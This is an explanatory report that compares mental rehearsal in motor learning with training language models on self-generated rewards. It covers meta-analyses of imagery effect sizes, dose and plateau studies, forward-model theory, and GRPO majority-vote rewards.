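# What mental rehearsal research suggests about self-training without external feedback

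## Practising without feedback: the basic terms

Mental practice is the repeated imagining of a movement to get better at it. Athletes, musicians and people relearning movements after a stroke use it. Formal study of it goes back to the 1940s, according to *An emerging paradigm*, an article on imagery research. The person gets no external feedback on whether an imagined attempt succeeded. Some methods of training language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also lack external feedback. The model answers a question and is trained on a score that comes from its own answers instead of an answer key.

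Frank, Land and colleagues (2014), in *Mental Representation and Mental Practice*, tested mental rehearsal on 52 people who had never played golf. The task was to putt a ball three metres so that it stopped on a circle the size of a golf hole. For three days, thirteen of these beginners stood on an indoor green holding a putter, closed their eyes and imagined sixty putts a day. The script they listened to had the ball roll to the target and stop there, so every imagined putt was meant to succeed, whatever the person's real stroke would have done. Another thirteen people hit sixty real putts a day, a third group mixed real and imagined putts, and a fourth read a book about golf.

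*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) describes the machine version of practising without feedback. The researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems twice from the same starting point. In one run, a program compared each final answer with the known solution. In the other, which had no solutions, the model answered each problem sixteen times and its most frequent answer counted as right. That answer was wrong for 76 of the 256 problems in the first batch, but the training still rewarded it.

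People can learn without any external scoring of their attempts, even though no new information comes in. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) collects examples. When people are told that the left of three interlocking gears in a row is turning clockwise and are asked which way the right one turns, most run the gears in their mind and reach an answer (clockwise) that they did not have a moment earlier. Lombrozo's explanation is that thinking makes accessible something the learner already had in a less usable form. This implies a limit, because someone with a mistaken idea of how gears mesh would reach a wrong answer just as easily.

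### Imagery, practice and feedback

Motor imagery means imagining oneself performing a movement without making it. Moran and O'Shea (2020), in *Motor Imagery Practice and Cognitive Processes*, place this rehearsal in working memory, the system that holds and manipulates information for short periods. Imagining a single putt is motor imagery, and it becomes mental practice when someone repeats it systematically to improve the skill. In physical practice, the learner repeatedly performs the movement and perceives its real consequences.

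External feedback is information about the quality of an attempt that does not come from the learner's own predictions or judgement. By this definition, the sight of a ball rolling past the hole is external feedback, even though it reaches the golfer through the golfer's own eyes, because it comes from outside the golfer's expectations. Sports scientists often use the term more narrowly. In *Valid knowledge of performance provided by a motion capturing system*, Künzell, Knoblich and Stippler (2025) reserve "external" for what a coach or a video adds, and use "task-intrinsic" for information from sight, hearing, touch, muscle tension and the sense of where one's joints are. The wider meaning is better for a comparison with language models, because a model has no body and what matters is whether the score depends on any information from outside the model.

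The body and a coach supply different kinds of feedback. Without a coach, someone reaching for a plastic cup can see the gap between hand and cup closing, then feel whether the grip is tight enough to hold the cup without crushing it. But people can misread their own sensations. Künzell and colleagues give the example of beginner gymnasts who balance on one leg with the other stretched out behind them. The rear leg is often bent, but the beginner feels it as straight until a video shows otherwise.

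Coaches can comment on the result of a movement or on the movement itself. *The Role of Augmented Feedback on Motor Learning* (Moinuddin, Goel and Sethi, 2021) illustrates the difference with a golf lesson. "Your shot went into the right rough" is knowledge of results, and "Your backswing was short" is knowledge of performance. The physical group in the putting experiment had only knowledge of results, and only from seeing where the ball stopped. Nobody commented on their technique. The imagery group felt the putter in their hands and the floor under their feet, but they made no putt for these sensations to give them information about.

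### How a language model answers and learns

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses the question and everything written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This random drawing, called sampling, is why asking the same question sixteen times can produce several different answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe each token as an action and the text so far as the situation in which the model takes it. That description lets researchers apply reinforcement learning, a set of methods for learning from scored actions, to written answers.

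The numerical score for an attempt is called a reward. In mathematics, it is often 1 if the final answer matches a target and 0 if not. This is the most basic form of knowledge of results, since even a long solution may get only one digit, given at the end.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that fix its probabilities, so that answers with high rewards become more likely. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

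advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of its group

Many versions then divide by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times, writing 15 three times and 12 five times, and 15 is correct. With an answer key, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Before any division, each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.375. For each attempt, one can calculate a direction in which to adjust the parameters to make that exact text more probable. The update multiplies each direction by the attempt's advantage and adds up the results over all the attempts and problems in the batch. This makes the text that led to 15 more likely and the text that led to 12 less likely.

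Without the answer key, the majority answer is treated as correct. Five of the eight attempts answered 12, so those five each get an advantage of 0.375, and the three correct attempts each get −0.625. The arithmetic and the update rule are the same as before, but this problem, taken by itself, now pushes the model toward the wrong answer. If all eight attempts had agreed, every advantage would have been zero with or without the key, and the problem would have contributed nothing to the update.

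The example shows why *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the source of a reward and the rule for using it as separate choices. A verifiable reward comes from an outside check, such as a known answer, a program run or a proof checker, while a self-generated reward comes from the model's own outputs, confidence or judgement. The majority-vote reward is a self-generated reward given for agreement with the model's most frequent answer. Other self-generated rewards are given for confidence.

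Labels in the research literature can mislead. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classes majority voting and confidence scores as "unsupervised" reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although nothing outside the model verifies anything in those methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is a mixed case. People compare answers, and developers train a second model to imitate their preferences and assign the rewards. The information in those rewards originally came from outside, but nobody looks at each new attempt.

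### Revising an answer and changing the model

Self-critique means that a language model judges and revises its own answer, whether or not this leads to training. Lombrozo reports that a user asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, whether 420 is 60% of 700. GPT-4 first answered no, then calculated that 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrected itself in the same reply, without anyone pointing out the mistake.

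That exchange changed the text but not the model's parameters. Once the multiplication was written out, the next tokens could depend on the contradiction, which made a correction likely. A new conversation would start from the same probabilities and could start with the same mistake. To make the correction last, developers have to use it further, for example by training the model on its revised answers or turning its verdicts into rewards.

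Mental practice is more like training than revising, since the benefit is supposed to last until the golfer plays on a real green the next day. Revising an answer well may not improve a model's later answers, while training on its own votes may help even a model that revises badly.

### The four parts of a practice loop

Practice that improves a skill needs something that produces attempts, something that judges them and a rule that changes the learner. People also have an internal predictor of what an action will cause, which motor researchers call the forward model. The inverse model starts from a wanted effect and selects the action that should produce it. A golfer who wants the ball to stop three metres away uses the inverse model to choose a stroke and the forward model to predict where that stroke will send the ball. In physical practice, the golfer can then compare the wanted, predicted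 and actual results.

| Kind of practice | Produces attempts | Predicts results | Judges attempts | Changes the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical practice | The person, moving | Forward model | The person, perceiving the real outcome | Motor learning from real outcomes |
| Mental practice | The person, imagining | Forward model | The person, from the imagined outcome | Motor learning without real outcomes |
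| Self-critique, revision only | The model, writing an answer | No separate part | The same model, reading its answer | Nothing; only the answer changes |
| Training on self-generated rewards | The model, sampling answers | At most an estimate of the score | A vote, confidence measure or verdict from the model | Reinforcement learning update |
| Training on verifiable rewards | The model, sampling answers | At most an estimate of the score | An answer key, program run or proof checker | Reinforcement learning update |

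In physical practice, the golfer still judges the result, but the green provides evidence that the golfer did not make up. Mental practice, self-critique and self-generated rewards all lack such evidence, which is why this report compares them.

The fit is poorest in the predictions column. A forward model predicts an event in the world, such as a ball drifting left. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning for language models is an estimate of the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward as this estimate, while an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains a second network to make it. Neither method predicts anything about the answer except its score. A model that calculates 0.60 × 700 to check its own claim comes closer to what the golfer does, but the same network makes the claim and checks it.

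### Effect sizes, and what a match can show

Researchers measure improvement in motor skills in centimetres, seconds or points, so they convert their results to a common scale. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Suppose that beginners who did not practise putting leave the ball 50 cm from the target on average, those who practised leave it 45 cm away, and individual scores in both groups have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 cm. Then d = 5/10 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the practice group does better than about 69% of those who did not practise. If the standard deviation were 20 cm, the same 5 cm difference would give a d of 0.25.

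*The Representation of Motor (Inter)action, States of Action, and Learning* (Frank and Schack, 2017) cites a pooled analysis of many experiments that found an effect size of 0.53 for mental practice and 0.78 for physical practice. Effects of this size are hard to detect in a small study. In the putting experiment, no two groups differed significantly in accuracy after practice. But with thirteen people in each group, the experiment would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation more often than not, so its null result is weak evidence either way.

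Language-model studies usually report the percentage of problems solved, and there is no sound way to convert this into a d for comparison with golfers. The two kinds of study can still be compared by the conditions under which gains appear and by what happens as practice continues. Gains may level off (a plateau), or real performance may fall as training continues (a collapse). Gains can also differ in the kind of change that produces them. Sharpening, for instance, is training that concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favoured.

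Even a good match between motor findings and AI results would be weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the results on self-critique and self-generated rewards are already public. Frank and colleagues studied how practice changes a beginner's memory of a movement, and nobody designed their experiment, or the others like it, to inform AI research. With decades of motor experiments to choose from, anyone who knows how a training run ended can probably find a study that resembles it. Motor findings are more useful when they come with conditions, such as how much the learner already knew, because a condition can fail to carry over to AI, and such failures have to count against the comparison.

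## When mental practice helps and when it levels off

Mental practice usually improves performance, but the average effect size is probably smaller than the often-cited 0.53, and the gain depends on the task and on what the learner can already do. These averages come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments and usually give larger experiments more weight.

### The average gain

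Feltz and Landers (1983), in *The Effects of Mental Practice on Motor Skill Learning and Performance*, pooled 146 effect sizes from 60 studies and found that people who practised mentally outperformed people who did not practise, with an average d of 0.48. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, an early hint that the literature might overstate the benefit.

Feltz and Landers later redid the analysis with newer statistical methods in *A Revised Meta-analysis of the Mental Practice Literature on Motor Skill Learning*. This time they measured how much each group improved between a test before practice and a test afterwards, divided by the spread of scores on the first test. Across 48 studies, the average improvement was 0.79 with physical practice, 0.47 with mental practice and 0.22 with no practice. They noted that the 0.47 was close to their earlier 0.48, but it measures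 total improvement rather than the lead over people who did not practise. Those people improved too, perhaps because the first test gave them a little practice. Subtracting their 0.22 leaves a lead of about 0.25 for mental practice and 0.57 for physical practice. The subtraction is rough, since the groups do not all come from the same experiments, but it roughly halves the apparent effect of mental practice.

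The averages given earlier, 0.53 for mental practice and 0.78 for physical practice, come from *Does Mental Practice Enhance Performance* (Driskell, Copper and Moran, 1994). The average for mental practice is based on 35 studies and 62 effect sizes, according to a later review, *Learning motor actions via imagery* (Frank, Kraeutner and colleagues, 2023). The comparison groups did not practise the task.

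A quarter of a century later, Toth, McNeill and colleagues (2020), in *Does mental practice still enhance performance?*, applied the same method to 37 studies published between 1995 and 2018. The plain average was 0.42. After a correction for publication bias, it fell to 0.26. Toth and colleagues give the corrected result as a correlation, r = 0.131, which is the same result on another scale:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.262 / 0.991 = 0.264

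Publication bias arises when experiments with positive results are more likely to be published. It distorts small experiments most, because their results vary widely by chance. If the disappointing ones go unpublished, the remaining small experiments will show larger effects than the big ones do. Statisticians use this difference to estimate what the average would be if the missing results were included. With an effect of 0.42, the average person who practised mentally does better than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with about 60% for an effect of 0.26.

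The same reduction does not necessarily apply to the older averages, because the amount of missing research may differ. Feltz and Landers also searched for unpublished work, which made up half of the 96 sources they retrieved for the revised analysis. Still, two quite different corrections, subtracting the improvement of people who did not practise and adjusting for missing studies, both give a benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a better working figure than 0.53.

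More recent reviews have found larger average effects. *The effects of imagery interventions in sports* (Simonsmeier et al., 2021) found an average of 0.43, but this includes effects on motivation and emotion as well as performance. *The Effects of Imagery Practice on Athletes’ Performance* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) covered 86 randomised trials with 3,593 athletes and found an average effect of 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.67. The comparison groups had either no psychological training or a different kind.

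The 0.50 is uncorrected, and Liu and colleagues found clear signs of publication bias in their own data, so it doesn't show that the effect has recovered. When they pooled only the studies without significant results, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, although they calculated that no plausible amount of bias would cancel it entirely. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Estimates for narrower questions are also uncertain. *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance* puts the effect of imagery alone, against no intervention, at 0.75, but this comes from five studies and has an interval from 0.14 to 1.36. In *Effects of imagery practice on basketball-related skills and psychological outcomes* (July 2026), Shan, Yang and Wang called the benefits for basketball uncertain because most trials are small and measure different things.

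### Tasks that are mostly knowing what to do

Feltz and Landers found in 1983 that imagery helped more with cognitive tasks than with movement or strength tasks, and Toth and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the type of task. In this research, a "cognitive" task is still physical, but its main difficulty is knowing which movement comes next.

Ryan and Simons tested the distinction directly by comparing a balancing task with a maze, and then comparing two mazes that differed in how much control of movement they demanded. For the second comparison, reported in *What is Learned in Mental Practice of Motor Skills*, they recruited 60 male students. One group made twelve real attempts. A second made one real attempt, imagined nine more and then made two real ones. The third made one real attempt, rested and then made two more. The last two groups therefore had the same amount of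 real experience and differed only in the imagined attempts.

On the maze that needed little motor control, the students who had imagined most of their attempts did as well as those who had physically made all twelve. Physical practice was better on the more demanding maze and on the balancing task. A natural explanation is that someone who remembers a route can rehearse it correctly in their head, whereas imagining a balancing act doesn't produce the unexpected wobbles that the learner has to correct. The finding of no difference on the easy maze is tentative, though, because splitting sixty students across two tasks and three kinds of practice leaves about ten per group, even fewer than in the putting experiment.

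A study of foot movements suggests the same. In *The comparison between motor imagery and verbal rehearsal*, thirty people learned a sequence of six movements of the left foot, three up and three down. Ten imagined the sequence for five weeks, and their speed improved more than that of ten who did no mental practice. The other ten silently recited the foot positions without imagining the movement, and they also tended to improve more than the control group. If reciting the positions helps, imagery may work partly by strengthening people's memory of the order.

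On this evidence, practice without feedback should work best when the learner can already carry out each step but has trouble choosing or ordering them. This prediction can be applied to language models, because many of their errors in mathematics involve choosing a wrong step.

### Whether the learner can already make the movement

Most adults who try a new sport have done something similar before, as a beginner at golf has already swung a stick. To remove that head start, Mulder, Zijlstra and Zijlstra (2004), in *The role of motor imagery in learning a totally novel movement*, chose an action that many people have never managed, moving the big toe sideways, away from the other toes. People who could not do this at all gained nothing from imagining it. In their 2023 review, Frank and colleagues treat this as the clearest case of a true novice. The person can picture the toe moving but has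 no link between that picture and any command that would move it.

By contrast, novices do learn key-press sequences from imagery. In a typical experiment, a mark appears in one of four boxes on a screen and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. The marks follow a hidden repeating order, and people get faster as they learn it, often without noticing it. Frank and colleagues cite several studies in which imagined practice taught such sequences to beginners, sometimes about as well as real practice. In a less convincing study, *Effect of Motor Imagery on Serial Reaction Time Task Performance*, Prasomsri, Sakai and Ikeda (2025) had 15 people try imagined, real and mixed practice in different weeks. Reaction times improved after all three, but the study had no week without practice for comparison, so taking the test twice might by itself explain the improvement.

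The toe and key-press findings are compatible because "novice" means something different in each. Everyone in the key-press studies could already press a key with each finger and only had to learn a new order, whereas the novices in the toe research could not make the movement at all.

It is much less clear whether more expertise brings more benefit once a person has the basic movement. Driskell and colleagues found that experienced performers gained more, and suggested that imagery "may not be sufficient to guide performance" (quoted in *An emerging paradigm*) for beginners without a rough version of the skill. Feltz and Landers had found no significant difference between novices and experienced performers. Toth and colleagues tested nine possible influences, including expertise, and their summary lists only three that mattered: duration, type of task and type of imagery. Liu and colleagues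 found larger effects in amateur athletes than in elite ones.

People do not learn an action by imagining it unless they can already produce some version of it. Above that threshold, experts do not reliably gain more than intermediates. If the same pattern holds for language models, self-training will fail on problems a model never solves, however many attempts it makes, but stronger models would not necessarily gain more than weaker ones.

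### Imagined, real and mixed practice compared

Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1995) taught people a five-finger exercise on a piano keyboard. One group practised physically over five days, and another only mentally. The physical group played better. The researchers also used magnetic pulses through the scalp to map the brain area that controls the finger muscles. Frank and Schack report that this area had grown equally in both groups. A single two-hour session at a real keyboard then brought the mental group to the level that the physical group had reached in five days, according to Ruffino, Truong and colleagues (2021) in *Acquisition and consolidation processes following motor imagery practice*.

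The late jump suggests that the players had learned more from five days of imagery than their playing showed. But Ruffino and colleagues also cite another five-day comparison in which imagery changed both performance and brain activity less than physical practice did.

In the golf experiment described earlier, Frank and colleagues also looked for hidden learning in another way, by examining how the beginners organised the putt in memory. They divided the stroke into sixteen parts, such as checking the grip, rotating the shoulders back and hitting the ball. The computer displayed one part, and the participant judged whether each of the other fifteen belonged with it during the movement. This was repeated with every part as the reference, for a total of 240 judgements. A clustering program then grouped the parts that each person tended to put together. Skilled golfers' groups match the phases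 of the stroke, with preparation in one cluster and impact in another, while beginners' groups have no such order.

After three days, the beginners who had used imagery, alone or mixed with real putts, were closer to the expert pattern than those who had only hit real putts, but their putting was not correspondingly better. Frank and Schack describe average performance as following the usual order, with mixed practice first, followed by physical, mental and no practice. The differences were not significant, so that order is weak evidence about beginners in general.

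The memory result also warrants caution, for two reasons. The script that the imagery groups heard may itself have taught them how the parts of the stroke fit together. Everyone had also learned about the stroke from sources other than imagery, by watching a video of a skilled golfer and hitting sixty real putts in the first test.

The meta-analyses disagree about mixed practice. In the revised analysis by Feltz and Landers, it came second, behind physical practice alone. Simonsmeier and colleagues found it better than physical practice alone, both for performance and across all their outcomes. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the total amount of practice. Adding imagery to a full training programme gives the mixed group more practice, whereas replacing real attempts with imagined ones keeps the total the same. If mixed practice did better with equal totals, that would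 mean some imagined attempts were worth more than the real ones they replaced. In their 2023 review, Frank and colleagues report that mixed practice can match or beat physical practice even with equal totals, though much depends on the proportion and order of imagined and real attempts.

### How much practice, and how long the gain lasts

Driskell and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as practice sessions became longer, and they estimated the best length at 20.8 minutes, a figure more precise than the evidence allows. In 1983, Feltz and Landers found a curved relationship between the length of practice and its effect. When they revised their analysis, they no longer found that relationship, and they found no dependable relationship between the number of sessions and the effect. Simonsmeier and colleagues found that more intensive imagery training had larger effects.

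Liu and colleagues examined dose in the most detail. They recommend ten minutes of imagery, three times a week, for 100 days.

| Dose | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| 50 days | 0.47 | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| 100 days | 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.93 |
| Once a week | 0.09 | −0.24 to 0.42 |
| Three times a week | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.75 |
| Seven times a week | −0.13 | −0.85 to 0.55 |
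| 10 minutes | 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| 20 minutes | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.45 |
| 30 minutes | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.53 |
| 45 minutes | 0.93 | −0.10 to 2.11 |

These numbers do not justify such an exact prescription. Liu and colleagues analysed the three features separately, so possibly no single trial tested the recommended combination. Many of the intervals also overlap heavily. A referee pointed out in the article's published peer-review record that the estimate for 45 minutes is higher than the one for ten. Liu and colleagues replied that the 45-minute estimate was not statistically significant and that there were few data on such long sessions.

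Some of these estimates may also reflect the curves fitted to the trials more than the athletes' actual gains. The effect rises by 0.003 per day both from 20 to 50 days and from 50 to 100 days, as one would expect if all three values came from a single straight line. A straight line cannot show a levelling off, even if the athletes' gains did level off. For session length, a parabola through the first three values gives 0.94 at 45 minutes, almost exactly the reported 0.93, so the surprising benefit of very long sessions may come from the shape of the fitted curve.

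Experiments that assign people to different doses are more informative because the groups differ only in dose. In *Amount of mental practice and performance of a simple motor task*, 209 students threw darts with their weaker hand before and after imagining 25, 50 or 100 throws. All three groups improved more than a group that practised catching, and the three amounts worked equally well. A golf study, *Determining the optimal duration of mental practice for a self-paced putting task* (2002), also found no best length of practice.

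In a thesis on basketball free throws, Itoh concluded that the best doses of imagery were 20 repetitions, 13 minutes and four sessions a week. The four-session figure came from an experiment with 40 players in four groups, one of which did no imagery. Players with four weekly sessions scored significantly higher than that control group, but this doesn't show that four sessions work better than three or five.

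Findings also conflict on whether the benefit lasts. Driskell and colleagues reported that it fades with time after practice. *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change* describes a later meta-analysis that found no fading, even though it used the last available measurement from each study. That review also covers imagined behaviour well beyond motor skills, so it does not overturn the earlier result for movements. In the key-press experiment described below, learning survived a month without practice.

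### Levelling off, or just learning less

If imagery produces half the gain of physical practice, learners may be gaining less from each session but still improving, or they may be improving quickly and then stopping. Both patterns can produce the same score on a single test at the end of practice, and most of the experiments in the meta-analyses compare only a test before practice with one or two tests after it. Finding out whether imagery levels off requires repeated tests while practice continues.

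There is some evidence beyond the dart study that improvement levels off early within a single session. Ruffino and colleagues had people move a pencil back and forth between targets on a tablet as quickly and accurately as possible. Of three groups of fourteen, one made 72 real attempts, one imagined 72, and one only moved their eyes between the targets. The table gives the average time in seconds for a complete run.

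| Practice | Before | Straight after | 6 hours later | 24 hours after the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 7.95 | 6.94 | 7.10 | 7.11 |
| Imagined | 7.76 | 7.36 | 7.08 | 7.07 |
| Eye movements only | 8.01 | 7.92 | 7.94 | 7.87 |

On a combined measure of speed and accuracy, the physical group improved by about 12% straight after practice and the imagery group by about 5%. Accuracy barely changed, so the gains came mostly from speed. Imagining more attempts in one sitting did not increase the immediate improvement. Ten new people imagined 100 attempts instead of 72 and improved by only about 3%. They reported no more mental fatigue than the others, so tiredness does not seem to explain this.

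However, finding no difference between doses does not show that they work equally well. The dart study had about fifty people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of around 0.55 standard deviations, which is larger than most estimates of the entire effect of mental practice. Going from 25 to 100 imagined throws could have increased the benefit by half without the experiment detecting it. The group that imagined 100 pencil runs was even smaller.

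The times in the table also show that the comparison between the groups depends on when they are tested. At the end of the session, the imagery group had improved less than half as much as the physical group. But the imagery group went on improving for six hours after practice ended, while the physical group did not, and by then the two had made almost the same overall progress. These tests all took place within about a day of one training session, so they cannot show what happens when people keep practising for a week.

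Dahm and Rieger (2022) followed learning over a longer period in *Time course of learning sequence representations in action imagery practice*. Their participants practised a hidden sequence of twelve key presses in four sessions, at least two days apart. One group pressed the keys and the other imagined pressing them. Each session began with a test with actual key presses, and participants were tested again a few days after the last practice and about a month later. The tests included the practised sequence and unpractised ones. Subtracting the reaction time for the practised sequence from the time for an unpractised one measures how much a person has learned about that particular order, separate from getting faster at the task in general.

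This measure rose until the third test, which came after only two practice sessions, and then stayed flat. It was still there a month after practice ended. From the third test, it was also higher in the physical group than in the imagery group. General speed, however, was still improving when practice stopped. Averaged over both groups, reaction times on the first five tests were 532, 468, 444, 428 and 412 milliseconds.

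This is probably the best available evidence that imagery plateaus, but it has gaps. The finding that sequence learning stayed flat is an average across the imagery and physical groups. If it holds for both, levelling off is a feature of this task rather than a specific weakness of imagery, and imagery would differ only in reaching a lower plateau. The flat stretch during practice also covers only three tests.

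Before the fifth test, each member of the imagery group had made about 3,070 real key presses in the tests, more than the 2,880 they had imagined. These real presses cannot explain what the group learned about the practised sequence, because the tests used the other sequences just as often. They could well explain the improvement in general speed, but there is no way to know because the study had no group that took the tests without practising.

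Related experiments make a firm ceiling less likely. *Sequence representations after action-imagery practice of one-finger movements are effector-independent* (Dahm, Weigelt and Rieger, 2022) included a control group and found that both imagined and real practice taught a sequence in a form that carried over to the other hand, at similar rates. In the key-press experiment with four practice sessions, the imagery group showed no clear learning in the unpractised hand. *Kinesthetic vs. visual focus* (Dahm and Rieger, 2023) used a similar task over ten sessions and did find such learning. The instructions differed, so the extra sessions may not be the reason, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn nothing more from imagery after two sessions.

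None of these experiments found a collapse in real performance. Liu and colleagues estimated a negative effect for daily imagery in their review, but the interval runs from a large harm to a moderate benefit. Few of the studies could have detected a slow decline, though. The dart throwers imagined at most 100 throws, and the key-pressers returned to a real keyboard at every session. Some athletes in the sports trials used imagery for months, but they presumably kept training and competing, where they would soon discover if a habit worked only in their imagination.

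## How imagined movement changes later performance

People who imagine a movement learn nothing new about its real outcome, yet they usually perform it somewhat better afterwards. The most detailed explanation is that imagining the movement exposes mismatches between the learner's inverse and forward models. Other researchers think that imagery mainly organises what people remember about a movement, and some doubt that it depends on the motor system at all. *Imagery and motor learning* (Frank, Guillot and Vogt, 2024) introduces a collection of papers representing the competing views and reports no consensus on the mechanism.

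### From a wanted effect to a predicted one

Rieger, Boe and colleagues (2023) describe the internal-model account in *A theoretical perspective on action consequences in action imagery*. In a putt, the inverse model turns the desired effect into a motor command, which is a set of instructions to particular muscles. The command travels towards the muscles, and a copy goes to the forward model, which uses it to predict where the body will end up and what the golfer will see, hear and feel.

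These predictions are useful in ordinary movement because signals from the eyes and limbs arrive late and contain errors. Someone whose forward model predicts a miss can start correcting a reach before any sign of the miss is visible. According to *The multisensory nature of human action imagery* (Krüger, Hegele and Rieger, 2022), the prediction covers the whole series of sensations during a movement as well as its result.

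The same chain can run during imagery, as long as the brain blocks the command before it moves the body. The forward model can still produce a prediction if the block comes after the brain has copied the command, but not if it comes earlier, because there is no copy to use. Rieger and colleagues think that both early and late blocks occur. A fast, general block may act before the brain has selected any muscles, while a slower one affects only the body part that the person imagines moving.

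Real movement allows three comparisons between intended, predicted and actual effects. Imagery allows only one.

| Comparison | What a mismatch means | Possible in imagery? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended with actual | The attempt missed its goal | No |
| Predicted with actual | The forward model was wrong, or something unexpected interfered | No |
| Intended with predicted | The learner's own forward model does not expect the command to work | Yes |

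Comparing intended with predicted effects is informative only if the two can differ. If the inverse model always chose the command that the forward model predicted would succeed, every imagined attempt would be perfect and there would be nothing to correct. Krüger and colleagues point out that the intended effect given to the inverse model need not match the effect the forward model predicts. This is plausible, since a golfer may sense that a stroke is too soft without having been able to choose the right strength.

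### Why imagery does not correct the forward model

The philosopher Rick Grush developed a version of this account, called emulation theory, in 2004. *Imagining the way forward* (Hurst and Boe, 2022) compares it with four other theories of motor imagery. In Grush's theory, the "emulator" is a forward model, and imagery is the conscious experience of its predictions while the brain holds back the movement. During real movement, the brain also compares the predictions with actual sensations and uses the differences to improve later predictions.

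Grush suggested that the emulator might work like a Kalman filter, a statistical method that engineers use to combine a prediction with an imperfect measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

The gain, K, sets how far the observation changes the estimate. In simple cases like this one, it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the emulator predicts that a hand is 30 cm from the body, and vision indicates 34 cm. With a K of 0.5, the new estimate is 32 cm. K should be higher in good light, because the observation is more reliable, and lower in near darkness. In imagery, there is no observation, so K is zero and the new estimate is the same as the prediction. Hurst and Boe conclude that mental practice would presumably not change the emulator's predictions.

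Grush offered the filter as one possible way to build an emulator. Another would be to store associations between past commands and the sensations that followed them. The argument about imagery does not depend heavily on this choice, because any predictor that learns from real outcomes cannot learn without them.

Mental practice can still improve the movement, since the learner can use the predictions to choose a better command. But how much it helps depends on how accurate the predictions are. Hurst and Boe note that, if emulation theory is right, imagery based on an inaccurate emulator could even make performance worse.

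### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a golfer is putting to a hole 10 m away. Each unit of force sends the ball 1.0 m, but the golfer's forward model predicts 1.2 m. The inverse model first selects a force of 7. The forward model predicts a putt of 8.4 m, but the real ball would travel 7 m, stopping 3 m short of the hole. In imagery, the golfer can detect the 1.6 m gap between the intended and predicted distances, but not the 1.4 m gap between the predicted and actual distances.

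The imagined putt stops short, so the golfer imagines hitting harder. The golfer stops correcting at a force of 8.33, where the predicted distance is 1.2 × 8.33 = 10 m. A real putt with that force stops 1.67 m short of the hole.

If the golfer now hits real putts and corrects half of the forward model's error after each one, the first putt changes the predicted distance per unit of force from 1.2 m to 1.2 + 0.5 × (1.0 − 1.2) = 1.1 m. The golfer then uses the new prediction to choose the next force. A standard Kalman filter uses the same rule to estimate a current state, such as the position of a hand, but the rule can also adjust a prediction like this one.

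| Stage | Predicted metres per unit of force | Force chosen | Predicted distance | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 1.20 | 7.00 | 8.40 m | 7.00 m |
| After imagery | 1.20 | 8.33 | 10 m | 8.33 m |
| After more imagery | 1.20 | 8.33 | 10 m | 8.33 m |
| After one real putt | 1.10 | 9.09 | 10 m | 9.09 m |
| After two real putts | 1.05 | 9.52 | 10 m | 9.52 m |

Imagery reduced the real miss from 3 m to 1.67 m without any external feedback. It helped because the forward model, although wrong, was more accurate than the inverse model, which gave a force suited to a ball that travels 1.43 m per unit. The remaining miss came from the forward model's bias. Once the imagined putts were perfect, the golfer had no reason to change anything, so imagining more putts could not reduce the miss further.

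Whether imagery helps depends on the starting force. If the golfer had begun with a force of 9, the real putt would have stopped only 1 m short. The forward model would have predicted 10.8 m, so imagery would have lowered the force to 8.33 and increased the real miss to 1.67 m. In this simple model, imagery always leads to the same force, so it helps only if the golfer's first attempt would have missed by more than 1.67 m. This might be one reason experts do not reliably gain more from imagery than other people. Their predictions are better, but they also have smaller errors to remove.

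By the same reasoning, training a language model on its own judgements should help when those judgements are more accurate than its answers, and should stop helping once its answers satisfy them.

### Evidence that imagery involves prediction

Forward models are difficult to observe directly, so *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* (Kilteni, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) looked for a side effect of prediction. A touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the sensation and weakens it. If imagery produces the same prediction, a real touch should also feel weaker when it arrives while people imagine touching their own finger.

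In an experiment with twelve people, imagining pressing with one hand made a touch on the other feel about 9% weaker than when the first hand was relaxed, as did really pressing. A motorised probe pressed on each person's left index finger for three seconds with a force of between 1 and 3 newtons. Meanwhile, they relaxed their right hand, pressed their right index finger on a sensor just above the left one, or imagined pressing it. They then used a slider to make the probe press as hard as it had just done. They set an average of 2.09 newtons after relaxing, 1.90 after really pressing and 1.91 after imagining. Electrical recordings from a muscle that moves the right index finger showed no significant difference between imagining and resting.

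Imagining something takes attention, so the researchers tested whether distraction caused the effect. They moved the sensor and the right hand 25 cm to the side, so that the imagined press would no longer touch the left finger. In twelve new participants, imagery then had no significant effect on the touch. Imagery also had no significant effect in another group, who imagined pressing five seconds before the touch arrived.

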